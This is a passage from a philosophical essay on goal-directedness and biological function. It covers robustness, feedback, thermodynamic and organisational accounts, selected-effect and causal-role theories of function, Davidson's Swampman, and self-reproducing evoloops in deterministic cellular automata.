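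It is unclear which variables Nagel meant. Bedau worked through six possible versions of the requirement, most of them about the forces that push a system away from its end and the forces that restore it:

| Requirement | Marble | Blood | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | Fails | Passes | A pendulum passes if it hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature |
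| At least two independent forces restore the end | Fails | Passes | A steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it passes |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | Fails | Fails | Kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood, not to each other |
| Deflecting and restoring forces are independent | Fails | Fails | A regulator that works well keeps the two in balance |
| They are independent apart from the balance that the system itself produces | Passes | Passes | The bowl's shape produces its balance, which disappears if the bowl shatters |
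| The causal link between deflection and restoration is not simple and direct | Fails | Passes | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

For the last row, Bedau describes a pendulum with a balloon, a rubber band, an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a heater whose output depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These additions complicate the causes of the pendulum's motion but don't give it a goal, and he concludes that no amount of added complexity would.

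But none of these pendulums has a separate part that responds to how far the bob is from its resting place. The traffic on the bridge changes the length of the rubber band whatever the bob is doing, whereas the kidneys speed up *because* the blood has too much water. A drug could hold the kidneys at a fixed rate for a while, however much water the blood has, but nobody can set the force on the marble at a given spot without changing the bowl or gravity. Nagel seems to have been trying to capture this difference. Tugby treats independence and negative feedback as complementary requirements, and together they exclude the marble and all of Bedau's pendulums but not the regulation of water in the blood. Bedau claims in a note that feedback versions of the theory fail in a similar way, but the pendulums don't show this.

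Combining robustness with feedback therefore seems to be the best repair that refers only to a system's structure, but it still attributes the wrong goal to the diseased kidneys.

### Mayr's program

According to Okasha, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program, mainly genetic, guides it to an endpoint, where it stops. Learning can modify some of these programs, which Mayr called "open". A salmon, for example, swims until it reaches the stream where it hatched. The program that guides it existed before the journey began, so its arrival doesn't have to cause anything earlier. Mayr thought that feedback makes such processes more precise but doesn't give them their goal.

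The marble has no program and so has no goal. Mayr counted the regulation of body temperature as goal-directed, so he would presumably have counted the regulation of the blood's water content too, though the kidneys never reach an endpoint and stop. The program might also solve the problem of malfunction, because kidneys that hold the blood at 80% water are departing from a program that specifies 90%.

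Nagel replied that the knee-jerk reflex is just as much the product of a program, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. He also objected that we can't observe the program, so we must recognise goals in some other way. Okasha rejects this second objection because it confuses how we find out that something has a goal with what having a goal is. His own criticism is that genes switch on and off in response to conditions inside and outside the cell, so the genome isn't a fixed set of instructions that starts each process and steers it to its end. If "program" is only a metaphor for this, it can't distinguish kidneys from marbles.

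Okasha suggests replacing the program with an inner state that represents the goal. A thermostat's setting might be one, although Tugby suspects that calling it a representation is also a metaphor. Okasha doesn't claim that every bodily process contains a representation, and he leaves open whether the idea covers development and physiology. If it doesn't, he thinks we should take seriously the possibility that people project goals onto nature. Growing from a tadpole into a frog, regrowing a limb and finding a home stream have different explanations, and psychologists have found that even young children see purpose where there is none.

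However, differences in mechanism are weak evidence that we merely project purposes onto systems that seem goal-directed. Fly and octopus eyes work differently, but both are eyes. How an animal's kidneys would respond if it drank more doesn't depend on anyone's tendency to see purposes.

### Bedau's requirement that the end be good for something

Bedau's own solution is that the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. He imagines an animal that uses a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ to keep its balance, and people who use a marble in a bowl to test whether a surface is steady. The marble moves exactly as before, yet the organ and the instrument have functions and belong to goal-directed systems. Keeping a mammal's blood at 90% water also counts as goal-directed, since the mammal is better off at that level. When diseased kidneys hold the level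 at a steady 80%, that isn't the goal, because it is bad for the animal.

Bedau calls something "good for" a beneficiary when it promotes interests that the beneficiary has regardless of what anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant presumably doesn't want anything. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but it has no interests, so the water isn't *good* for it. Bedau doesn't explain why plants have interests and whirlpools don't. He says that would require a theory of value.

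The organ and the instrument illustrate functions more than goals. The marble helps an animal that already has goals keep its balance, much as the coat peg in Tugby's example serves its owner without having a goal of its own. A homing missile is a harder case for Bedau. It follows its target whether or not a hit benefits anyone, and he allows in a note that it may be enough for someone to have intended or expected a benefit. But then a missile that came together by accident would have no goal, even if it chased aircraft in the same way. Tugby explains that supporters of the systems view would say it does have one.

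These judgements conflict less if they concern different questions. The accidental missile plausibly has a goal in the sense that its workings, and not an observer's description, direct it to its target. It is much less clear that the goal is the missile's *own*, because nothing goes better or worse for the missile. Bedau's requirement looks more convincing as an account of what makes a goal the system's own. It also doesn't depend on alternative futures, since a plant in a deterministic world is still better off with water.

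### Heylighen's attractor far from equilibrium

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen defines goal-directedness using thermodynamics, without reference to values. He interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. He argues that this explains the usual signs of goal-directedness, including plasticity, persistence and negative feedback, because a system automatically compensates for any disturbance that leaves it within the same basin of attraction.

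A system is at thermodynamic equilibrium when no energy or matter flows through it and nothing in it tends to change. The marble at the bottom of the bowl needs no supply of energy to stay there. The mammal's blood keeps its composition only as long as cells burn fuel, so it begins to change once the animal dies. Heylighen's requirement therefore excludes the marble but not the blood.

However, Heylighen's account seems to count Bedau's whirlpool as goal-directed. The whirlpool forms again after someone stirs the water, and it lasts only while water flows through it. It looks like an attractor far from equilibrium, yet few people would say that it has a goal. Heylighen also connects goals with complex networks of reactions that form self-maintaining organisations, and this may be the more important part of his account. A whirlpool in a bath doesn't maintain the conditions it needs, since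 it helps to drain the water it depends on.

The central point of Deacon and García-Valdecasas's *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* is that self-organising processes tend to undermine themselves, and teleology begins when several of them are linked so that each provides conditions that support and limit the others. An animal's heart and kidneys depend on each other in a similar way. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, likewise treat goals as temporary attractors within the activity by which an organism maintains itself. Organisms then differ from whirlpools in their mutual maintenance, not just their distance from equilibrium, but this requirement also excludes thermostats.

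A closed system can still meet the requirement for a time. The homeostat, sealed in a box with its batteries, stays away from equilibrium until the batteries run down.

### When the system never reaches its goal

The marble shows that a system can be robust without having a goal. The cat at the empty mousehole has a goal but never reaches it by any route, and its behaviour doesn't settle what the goal is. Tugby gives the example of his baby son crying at night while his parents slept. The crying brought neither milk nor a cuddle, so its results can't show which he was crying for.

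The obvious remedy is to define the goal by what *would* have happened: the cat is trying to catch a mouse if it would have caught one had one appeared. Tugby compares such definitions with attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what a thing would do if something struck it. The same kinds of counterexample affect both:

- At the moment the mouse appears, the cat's owner offers it some salmon, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. The conditional is false, though the cat was waiting for a mouse.
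- One can add that the cat's relevant inner properties must stay the same. But suppose a bird of prey hunts where shadows always spoil its aim, so that it wounds its prey and never kills it. Its inner properties don't change, and the conditional suggests that it aims only to wound.
- The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream. The conditional about cream is true, though the cat wasn't crouching there for cream.

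Adding "provided that no obstacle intervenes" makes the definition empty if an obstacle is whatever keeps the cat from the mouse. The definition would then amount to "the cat catches the mouse unless something stops it". Tugby also asks what makes the right conditionals true. If the answer is that the cat wants a mouse, the definition is circular because it relies on the goal it was meant to explain.

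Tugby instead treats goal-directedness as a *power*, a real property that is by nature directed at some outcome. Sugar is soluble even if it never touches water, and a cat can have a power directed at catching mice even if it never catches one. On this view, powers explain the conditionals rather than consist in them. An electron's charge is also directed at certain effects, but only complex systems whose powers are plastic and persistent have goals. The blood qualifies, while the marble's status depends on how much complexity and robustness one requires. Tugby concedes that impossible goals are a difficulty, because it's unclear how anything could have a power to do what can't be done.

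His counterexamples are a serious problem for one-sentence definitions of a cat's goal, but less of a problem for the idea that robustness needs no irreducible purpose. In the four-state map of the opening section, the system would have reached state 3 if it had started in state 1, because the arrows run from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. This explanation doesn't refer to goals. We can answer questions about what would have happened in any fully specified deterministic system the same way, using its laws and present state, so determinism helps someone who wants to explain robustness without purpose.

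Tugby could reply that the laws themselves describe powers. But then the marble's weight is also directed at an outcome, and the disagreement is about laws of nature in general. The arrows can't determine which of several robust outcomes, such as the mouse and the cream, is the goal, or show that 80% is a failure rather than a goal.

### A thermostat in a room that never cools

A thermostat set to twenty degrees is in a room that never falls below twenty-one, so it has never turned on the heater. Next to it hangs a dummy with the same case and dial but no wires. Neither has ever affected the room's temperature. But if the room had cooled below twenty, the thermostat would have switched on the heater and the dummy would have done nothing. This difference comes from their wiring, which an electrician could check without cooling the room.

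Robustness is a disposition, and a system can have a disposition without ever exercising it. A sugar lump that burns before it ever touches water was still soluble. Tugby accepts that a thermostat that stays switched off for ever can count as goal-directed, and he calls the goal-directedness of a missile still in its holding bay "latent". His definition of persistence is already conditional, since it concerns what a system does *if* disturbances occur. His definition of plasticity must be conditional too if it is to cover a system that runs only once.

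It is fair to object that the idle thermostat has a goal without showing any goal-directed behaviour, but such behaviour doesn't need a disturbance either. A falcon that flies straight at a stationary pigeon is aiming at it. That requires that the falcon would have changed course if the pigeon had moved.

The idle thermostat also creates a problem for Heylighen. If the room and everything around it are at twenty-one degrees, no heat flows, and the thermostat isn't holding anything away from equilibrium. Under his requirement, the thermostat would have no goal unless we also read the requirement conditionally, as referring to the state it would maintain in the cold. Organisms raise this problem less often because they are rarely free of disturbance. Even in perfect surroundings, an active animal's own workings cause its blood to lose water and its cells to wear out.

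### Starting states that never occur

Nothing outside a closed system can disturb it, but it can still have the disposition. Let *X* be the set of all its possible states and *F* the rule that takes each state to the next. The actual history visits only some members of *X*, but *F* is defined for all of them. If *G* is a set of states that the system stays in once it has entered, then its basin of attraction is:

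*B* = { *x* in *X* : *F*ⁿ(*x*) is in *G* for some *n* }

If *B* is much larger than *G*, the system is robust with respect to *G*, even if its actual history begins in *G* and never leaves.

We can test a system by varying its starting state instead of disturbing it from outside, because a pushed system behaves as if it had started where the push left it. The exceptions are disturbances that change the system's rule, such as breaking the bowl or reversing a wire. To include those, we have to treat the state of the bowl or the wire as one of the system's variables, as Ashby did with the switches of his homeostat. The detailed states of a reversible system never merge, so different starts can end in the same place only if we coarse-grain, grouping many detailed states into one.

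One objection to treating purpose as robustness is that two worlds in which exactly the same things happen can't differ in whether they have a goal. Suppose the four-state map starts in state 3, so its whole history is 3, 3, 3 and so on. A second map, in which every state leads only to itself, has the same history if it also starts in 3. The two maps differ only in what would happen from starts that never occur, because state 3 attracts two other states in the first map and none in the second.

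One reply is that the difference lies in the rules, and we describe it by talking about starts that never occur, just as we describe the difference between the thermostat and the dummy by talking about a cold day. This reply works if either laws are more than a summary of what happens or, as Tugby believes, things have real powers. Anyone who rejects it can no longer call an unvisited state part of a basin of attraction, or call a system reversible because *every* state has one predecessor.

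Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume can't give this reply, because they hold that laws only summarise the pattern of actual events. Nothing in the history 3, 3, 3 favours one map over the other, so for them the objection succeeds here. But a richer history can favour one rule. The rule of the Game of Life covers only eighteen cases, since a live or dead cell can have from zero to eight live neighbours, and a busy grid can soon run through all of them. Those events then support a single simple rule, which determines what would have followed from arrangements the grid never had. So even on Hume's view, a large closed world can contain facts about what would have followed from starts that never occur.

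Both replies leave open which starting states should count, and so how to choose Nagel's range *K*. For a thermostat in a house, we can base the range on the weather and the draughts. A closed world as a whole has no surroundings, and although we can count its states, nothing in its single history shows that each should count equally. For a pattern inside that world, we can use the collisions and other changes that actually happen there. Robustness is therefore easier to define for parts of a closed world than for the whole.

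## The heart and its accidental duplicate: purpose as function

Diseased kidneys that reliably hold the blood at 80% water are *for* doing something else, and robustness can't explain the difference between what they do and what they are for. The heart is a simpler case. Each beat pumps blood and makes a thump. *Teleological Notions in Biology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives as an example the physician William Harvey's 1616 declaration that the heart's chief function is to pump blood through the arteries. Few people would say that its function is to thump, yet both effects are equally regular, and in a deterministic world earlier states fix both.

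Philosophers have tried to explain why the heart is for pumping blood and not for thumping by appealing to its history, its role in explaining what the body can do, the organism's goals, or the way a living body keeps itself going. These explanations lead to different conclusions about a thought experiment in Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. Davidson was interested in whether Swampman has thoughts, but the case also raises a question about function, because Swampman has a muscle in his chest that pumps blood and thumps, and it is much less obvious that this muscle is *for* pumping.

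### There because it pumps

Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) offered a formula that covers both organs and tools. As Tugby reports it, the function of X is Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a result of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and blood gets pumped because hearts are there, so pumping meets both conditions. Thumping fails the first condition because it doesn't explain why hearts are there. The formula also applies to chairs, since people make them because one can sit on them.

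Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected that Wright's formula depends entirely on the word "because". "The heart is there because it pumps" sounds right and "the heart is there because it thumps" sounds wrong, but that difference is what Wright set out to explain. Christopher Boorse's *Wright on Functions* (1976) added a counterexample. Poisonous gas escapes through a break in a laboratory hose and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The break is still there because it lets out gas, and gas escapes because the break is there. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but letting out gas isn't the break's function. Wright's formula therefore needs a more specific kind of "because".

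### A history of selection

Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), explained function in terms of natural selection. On the selected-effect account, pumping is the heart's function because earlier hearts pumped, this helped their owners to survive and reproduce, and the descendants inherited hearts as a result. Thumping spread along with pumping, but selection favoured hearts only for the pumping, since a silent pump would have served those animals equally well and a heart that thumped without moving blood would have killed them.

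This account explains failure well. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what ancestral hearts did, not on what it can do now. Likewise, kidneys that hold the blood at 80% are failing to do what kidneys were selected for.

The account works less well for traits whose use has changed. Tugby mentions the eyes of fish that live in darkness, which seem to keep a function they no longer perform, and the flippers of sea turtles, which dig holes for eggs although selection probably didn't shape them for digging. One reply is to count only recent selection. Turtles that dig badly presumably leave fewer young, so selection may now maintain flippers partly for digging, but it no longer maintains the fish's eyes for sight. This helps with turtles but not with a useful trait so new that selection has had no time to act on it.

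Critics also pointed out that Harvey knew the heart's function without knowing anything about evolution. Neander replied that she was analysing the notion modern biologists use. Scientists can refine what a term means as their theories improve, and Harvey could identify the right effect without knowing what made it the function.

Cummins raised the deeper objection that selection doesn't explain why an organism has the parts it has. An organism inherits a genetic plan. A mutation changes the plan whether or not the change is useful, and selection can only weed out bad plans afterwards. He gave the example of the contractile vacuole, a small organ that expels excess water from single-celled animals in fresh water. Some marine species have one too, although they have no excess water to expel. Cummins concluded that what the vacuole does is irrelevant to why it is there.

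This argument is strong against the claim that pumping explains why a particular animal, given its parents, has a heart. But Cummins allowed that selection can explain why animals of a certain *sort* exist, which is close to what defenders of the selected-effect account need to show. Hearts also evolved through many small changes, and selection affects where the next useful mutation can occur by determining which animals leave descendants.

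None of this history requires chance. Selection requires that organisms vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring because of how they differ. The copying errors that produce new variants can have fully determined causes. Selection can even occur inside a deterministic cellular automaton.

### A part in an explanation

Cummins thought that functions answer a different question, namely how a system manages to do what it does. On an assembly line, no single worker can build the finished product, but the line can, because each worker does one task and the tasks fit together in a certain order. A worker's function is the task that we cite in explaining what the whole line can do. In general, *x* has the function of doing *f* in a system *s*, relative to some analysis of how *s* is able to do *g*, if:

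- *x* is able to do *f* in *s*, and
- the analysis correctly explains how *s* can do *g*, partly by citing this ability of *x*.

*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* applies the definition to the circulatory system, which can carry oxygen, waste and hormones around the body. The paper explains this ability in terms of simpler ones, such as pumping and directing flow, and the heart contributes the pumping.

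The heart's thump is harder to exclude from its functions than it seems. Cummins imagined someone explaining how the circulatory system produces its characteristic "circulatory noise". Each part makes its own sound, and the heart contributes the throb. This is true, so relative to this analysis the heart seems to function as a noise-maker. Cummins replied that such an analysis has little point. An analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the ability of the whole and different in kind from it, and that the parts need a complex organisation to produce it. Explaining a noise by smaller noises meets these criteria poorly. He accepted that how appropriate it is to speak of functions is therefore a matter of degree.

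Tugby objects that functions then depend on what observers want to explain, although hearts were for pumping before anyone took an interest in them. Cummins has a partial answer, since the observer doesn't decide how much organisation a system needs to do something. But the observer still chooses which of the system's abilities to explain. Mist can produce rainbows, and explaining the optics would not show that mist is *for* producing them.

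The definition also accounts poorly for malfunction. A heart in cardiac arrest can't pump, so it doesn't meet the first condition and has no pumping function to fail at. Neander (2017) argued in *Functional analysis and the species design* that explanations of how bodies work need a notion of normal, proper function as well as a minimal one, and that neither is the notion Cummins originally defined.

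Determinism makes no difference to the causal roles of a system's parts. A part's abilities are what it would do under certain conditions, and an engineer could analyse a pump the same way whether the laws governing it were deterministic or statistical.

### A contribution to a goal

On Boorse's goal-contribution account, functions depend on goals. In Tugby's version, X performs the function Z at a given time if, by doing Z then, it helps bring about a goal of some goal-directed system. A heart's pumping helps an animal stay alive, while its thumping by itself normally doesn't.

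Boorse distinguished performing a function from having one. A pocketbook that stops a bullet performs a function for the soldier who carries it, but stopping bullets isn't what pocketbooks are for. A part's contribution is its *normal* function if parts of that type typically make the same contribution in organisms of the same species, sex and age group. A single diseased heart can fail to meet this standard. The standard would work less well if disease weakened almost everyone's heart, because feeble pumping would then be typical.

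The heart's thump is a problem for this view too, because doctors use heart sounds to diagnose illness, so the sounds sometimes help to keep people alive. Noses pose the same problem because they hold up spectacles. Boorse accepted that if enough people wear spectacles, supporting them can become a normal function of the nose. By the same reasoning, thumping could become a function of the heart if stethoscopes were common enough. This follows from defining a trait's function by what the trait contributes rather than by its origin, though some people will find it absurd.

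The account is only as clear as its notion of a goal. If goals consist in robustness or feedback, a deterministic system can have them in the ways already described, and its parts can have functions. But those functions can't explain what makes the system goal-directed, because they presuppose that it is.

### A loop that has to keep running

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Álvaro Moreno (2009) wanted to explain functions without relying on evolutionary history or an observer's interests. Like Wright, they began from the thought that a function seems to explain why the part that has it exists. On their organisational account, the explanation lies within the life of a single organism. The heart pumps blood, the blood carries oxygen to the lungs, the liver and the heart's own muscle, and these organs in turn keep the heart supplied. The heart is still there today partly because it pumped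 yesterday, but its thump plays no part in this loop.

The break in Boorse's hose also lasts because of what it does, but nothing in the laboratory depends on it. In an organism, each part depends on the others and they depend on it. Barandiaran and Rama add that this dependence determines how *much* a part should do. The other organs need blood at a certain rate, which changes with circumstances, just as someone who hasn't breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster. A weak heart is therefore malfunctioning even if it pumps steadily. Kidneys that hold blood at 80% water are also malfunctioning, because the organs around them need it to contain more.

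Reproduction is a problem for the account. Cummins mentioned salmon that die as a result of reproducing, whose sex organs plainly don't help to maintain the individual fish. One can reply that the organisation that maintains itself extends from parents to offspring. This is plausible, but it brings ancestry back into an account that was meant to work without it.

Self-maintenance matters only if the system would otherwise fall apart. Supporters call such a system *precarious*. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) describes living organisation in terms of constraints, structures that channel a process as an artery wall channels blood. The body's constraints decay and are rebuilt, at different speeds for different structures, by processes that depend on them.

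A simple model shows what this requires of a deterministic world. Let *c* be the condition of the heart muscle on a scale from 0 to 100. The muscle loses a tenth of its condition every day. If its condition is at least 50, it moves enough blood for the body to rebuild 10 points:

*c*ₙ₊₁ = 0.9*c*ₙ + 10, if *c*ₙ is at least 50
*c*ₙ₊₁ = 0.9*c*ₙ, if *c*ₙ is below 50

A heart's starting value determines all its later values. A heart that starts at 100 loses 10 points and regains 10 every day, so it stays at 100. One that starts at 60 goes to 64, then 67.6, and keeps climbing towards 100. One that starts at 40 goes to 36, then 32.4, and keeps declining towards 0.

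The heart that starts at 100 never breaks down, and nothing outside ever damages it. It is still precarious, because it wears down every day and would decay if the body stopped rebuilding it. Precariousness therefore requires wear from within and a possible breakdown, but no outside disturbance. The breakdown is possible in the sense that other starting states would lead to it, even though the state of 100 has only one future. A stone in a world without weathering would also stay the same for ever, but its persistence wouldn't depend on anything its parts did.

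The body needs food and oxygen from outside, and López-Díaz and Gershenson include this openness to matter in their definition of an autonomous system. But eating a meal isn't a disturbance. A closed deterministic world could contain an animal and its food, and the animal's heart would have a function as long as the food lasted. The closed world as a whole takes nothing in, so it couldn't be an organism of this kind.

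### Swampman's heart

The accounts largely agree about ordinary hearts and disagree about the copy's.

| Account | Is Swampman's heart for pumping? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | No | It has no ancestors |
| Causal role | Yes | Its pumping explains how his body moves oxygen |
| Goal contribution | Yes, if Swampman has goals | Its pumping helps to keep him alive |
| Organisational | Yes, once the loop is running | His organs and his heart keep one another going |

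Two of these verdicts need qualifying. On Boorse's view, the copy's heart performs a function from its first useful beat, but whether pumping is its *normal* function depends on whether Swampman counts as human, since normal function is defined relative to a species. If the organisational account includes Wright's idea that functions explain why parts exist, the heart has no function in its first instant, because nothing it has done explains why it is there. It acquires one only when its own pumping has begun to sustain it, perhaps a few minutes later.

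Millikan accepted the selected-effect account's answer, though most people's first reaction is that it is wrong. She had already said in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would lack beliefs and intentions because it had the wrong history. She later compared her definition to the claim that water is H₂O, which identifies what water in the actual world consists of and so isn't refuted by an imagined liquid that only looks like water. She also argued that biologists can learn about one human heart from another because the two have a common origin, whereas Swampman's resemblance to us is a coincidence. Her position is less harsh than it sounds, because *Biofunctions* recognises functions in Cummins's sense alongside her "proper functions", so she can agree that the copy's heart plays a pumping role and deny only that it is *supposed* to pump.

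Neander argues that biologists need the notion of function to supply a standard that a part can fail to meet, and on her view, what selection favoured in the part's ancestors sets that standard. Biologists have no real swamp creatures to explain, so she didn't think intuitions about imaginary ones should decide what "function" means in biology.

The lightning could instead have produced a body whose heart was in condition 40. A doctor would have called Davidson's own heart diseased if it had been in that condition. On Neander's view, nothing is wrong with the copy's heart, because it doesn't descend from better hearts. But the copy's other organs need more blood than this heart delivers, and they will soon fail. Their need seems to set a standard that doesn't depend on ancestry, which weakens the argument that only history can provide one. Millikan's comparison with water holds up better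 because it doesn't require history to be the only possible source of a standard.

Determinism sharpens the disagreement about history. If Davidson and Swampman were in the same state and the same surroundings, each in his own copy of a deterministic world, their hearts would beat identically from then on. Knowing about a history of selection would not help predict what either heart will do. Neander grants in her 2017 paper that selected functions lack this sort of causal efficacy, but argues that they can still be a significant part of physiologists' explanations.

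In a world that isn't reversible, like the four-state map, two histories could lead to exactly the same total state, one with generations of selection behind its hearts and one without. The present state would then determine everything that happens next, but not whether the hearts have selected functions. In a reversible world, the complete present state also determines the past, so Swampman's surroundings would have to differ somewhere from those of a man with parents, even if his body didn't.

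### From functions to goals

Settling what the heart is for doesn't show that anything is pursuing a goal. A stick insect's shape has the function of hiding the insect from predators, but the shape doesn't aim at anything. A block of wood doesn't try to hold a door open either, though Cummins remarked that holding it open becomes the block's function if someone regularly uses it that way.

One response is that the objection gets the order of explanation backwards. Tugby, like Boorse, explains functions in terms of goals. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, also holds that a function statement explains why something takes part in a goal-directed activity and so contributes to an agent's goal. The block has a function because a person wants the door open. On these views, functions are evidence of goals, but goals can't consist in functions.

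Barandiaran and Rama instead derive both from self-maintenance. An animal's habits resemble its organs in that use strengthens them. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but an animal has a web of habits that depend on one another. Its goals are temporary attractors that constrain which habits it uses.

They don't simply identify goals with attractors, because then there would be no such thing as error. Wherever the animal ended up would count as its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. The heart model illustrates the problem, since 0 is as much an attractor as 100. Barandiaran and Rama therefore add requirements that cover the whole course of an action:

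- The goal must shape the behaviour from the start. Someone who happens upon a fifty-euro note wasn't walking in order to find it, though they do bend down in order to pick it up.
- The animal must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method.
- Success must release the animal to do something else, and failure must lead it to adjust, try another way or give up. A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating its programme does none of these.

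Barandiaran and Rama apply this to an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants between eight and twelve months old. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. For Barandiaran and Rama, the infant's goal is the toy, and reaching for A is a mistake because it no longer serves that goal. If a goal were just wherever behaviour tends to end up, A would be the goal and there would be no mistake. The error becomes more robust with more trials at A, which fits the idea that habits strengthen with use.

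One variation suggests that we can't infer a goal from success alone. If someone moves the infant to the other side of the table after the trials at A, the infant finds the toy at B because it keeps reaching to the same side of its body, the same habit that produced the error. Whether the infant was looking for the toy depends on what it would have done if it had found nothing, rather than on where it reached.

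Barandiaran and Rama's account of goal-directed behaviour is compatible with determinism, even though they contrast such behaviour with a process caused by "fixed antecedent conditions". They object to a process that couldn't adapt if an obstacle appeared. They require that compensation be *potential*, so the obstacle need not occur. An infant in a deterministic world can meet this requirement if a different hiding place would have led, by the same laws, to a different search.

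López-Díaz and Gershenson define goal-directedness more simply, as maintenance biased towards viability, the conditions in which the organism can go on existing. They reserve "agency" for systems that also adjust their interactions with the environment in anticipation of possible futures. They argue that stability alone doesn't show where a system's norms come from, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable. A user sets the norm for a thermostat, whereas a cell rebuilds the structures on which its survival depends.

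The heart model shows why "bias" matters. The body rebuilds the same 10 points whether the heart is at 60 or at 100, and the heart's condition rises only because a weaker muscle loses less, much as the marble rolls back down the bowl. If the body rebuilt *more* when the muscle was weaker, it would be responding to a threat to its own survival. Self-maintenance would then supply the standard of success, and feedback would direct the body towards it. Together they answer the objection for a body that regulates itself, but the heart remains a part with a function and no goal of its own.

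It is less clear that every goal serves viability. The salmon swims upstream to its death, and people go to great trouble for things that don't help them survive. Nahas criticises theories that base purpose on self-maintenance for taking too narrow a view of what purposes can be about. Barandiaran and Rama would reply that an animal maintains a way of behaving as well as a body. In their example, someone at a party searches the house, a shop and a café for ginger ale, because drinking it from a particular glass is part of who they are. This covers many more goals, but it makes "self-maintenance" a much looser requirement than it was for the heart, which fails within minutes if its own muscle gets no blood.

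## Self-copying loops: natural selection inside a cellular automaton

On the selected-effect account, a part has a function only if it has a history of selection. Such a history doesn't require chance. For example, patterns called evoloops copy themselves, vary and compete in a cellular automaton that has no randomness.

### How Langton's loop copies itself

The mathematician John von Neumann devised cellular automata around 1950 to find out how a machine would have to be organised to reproduce itself. His design used 29 states per cell and could build any machine described on its tape, including a copy of itself. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, looked for a much simpler design. He didn't count a pattern as self-reproducing if it multiplied only because of the grid's rule, as happens under one rule that soon turns a single live cell into five separate live cells.

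He required a pattern to direct the building of its copy and to use its stored information both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy. Living cells do the same with their DNA, making proteins from it and duplicating it before they divide.

Langton's loop lives on a grid with eight states, where a cell's next state depends on itself and the four cells that share an edge with it. The loop is a square tube with a short arm, and it fits into a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells. Cells in state 1 form the core of the tube, and cells in state 2 form a sheath on either side. Eight signals circulate in the core, six of them 7s and two of them 4s, each with a 0 behind it. Copying works as follows:

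1. Each signal splits in two at the junction where the arm leaves the loop. One copy continues round the loop and the other travels down the arm.
2. When a 7 reaches the end of the arm, the arm grows by one cell. Two 4s in a row make it turn left. One circuit of the eight signals therefore builds one side and one corner.
3. As the signals keep circulating, the arm builds the remaining sides until it runs into itself and fuses, which closes the new loop.
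4. Signals collide at the new junction and produce two others. One travels back towards the parent, removes the connection and starts a new arm there. The other starts an arm on the offspring.

After 151 steps the offspring is an exact copy of its parent. The signals that built it now circulate inside it, so they serve both as instructions and as data.

Each loop builds its next copy a quarter turn anticlockwise from the last. If another loop already occupies that space, the arm retracts and a sheath cell blocks the core, erasing the signals one by one and leaving an empty loop. Langton compared the growing colony to a coral reef, with a living fringe around a dead centre. The first loop makes four copies. Its immediate offspring are identical to it but make only two each, because they have less free space around them.

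These loops have heredity, but selection cannot occur among them because the copies never differ. Dead loops also permanently fill the middle of the colony.

### Collisions instead of random mutations

Hiroki Sayama, a researcher in artificial life, removed both obstacles. He first added a ninth state that dissolves loops. It appears in arrangements of cells that aren't part of normal copying, often because of overcrowding, and spreads through connected loop cells, turning them into empty background that other loops can use. In *A new structurally dissolvable self-reproducing loop evolving in a simple cellular automata space* (1999), Sayama also revised the rule so that loops could keep working in more kinds of situations, which produced the evoloop. With nine states and five cells in each neighbourhood, the evoloop's rule has 9⁵ = 59,049 cases, and none of them is defined in terms of loops,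 mutations or fitness.

Variants arise when loops collide. If a growing arm runs into another loop, one of the 7s can be lost, and that side of the offspring comes out shorter. In *Variation of evoloops by direct interaction of phenotypes*, Sayama (1998) describes a collision that altered the arm of a size-9 loop and produced a slightly smaller, rectangular variant. This variant then produced a loop of size 7 that could copy itself. The change was heritable because a loop's signals determine the size of its offspring.

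Salzberg (2003), in *Emergent Evolutionary Dynamics of Self-Reproducing Cellular Automata*, contrasts this with most simulated evolution, in which a program alters the organisms' code with pseudo-random numbers and the programmer decides in advance which changes are likely. In the evoloop world, the positions of the other loops determine each change. Each collision arises within the grid, and restarting the grid from the same state makes the same loops collide at the same steps. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, describe this as Darwinian evolution guaranteed to play out the same way from the same start.

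*Spontaneous evolution of the evoloops in finite space* (Sayama, 1998) presents a run that began with a loop of size 13 on a grid of 200 by 200 cells. The grid's opposite edges were joined, so nothing could enter or leave. Smaller loops appeared and displaced larger ones until loops of size 4 filled the space. Salzberg's thesis reports size-4 loops replacing a population of size-8 loops in the same way, and a trend towards smaller loops on grids of up to 2,000 by 2,000 cells. Smaller loops take over mainly because they copy themselves faster.

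### Evolution after the loops stop shrinking

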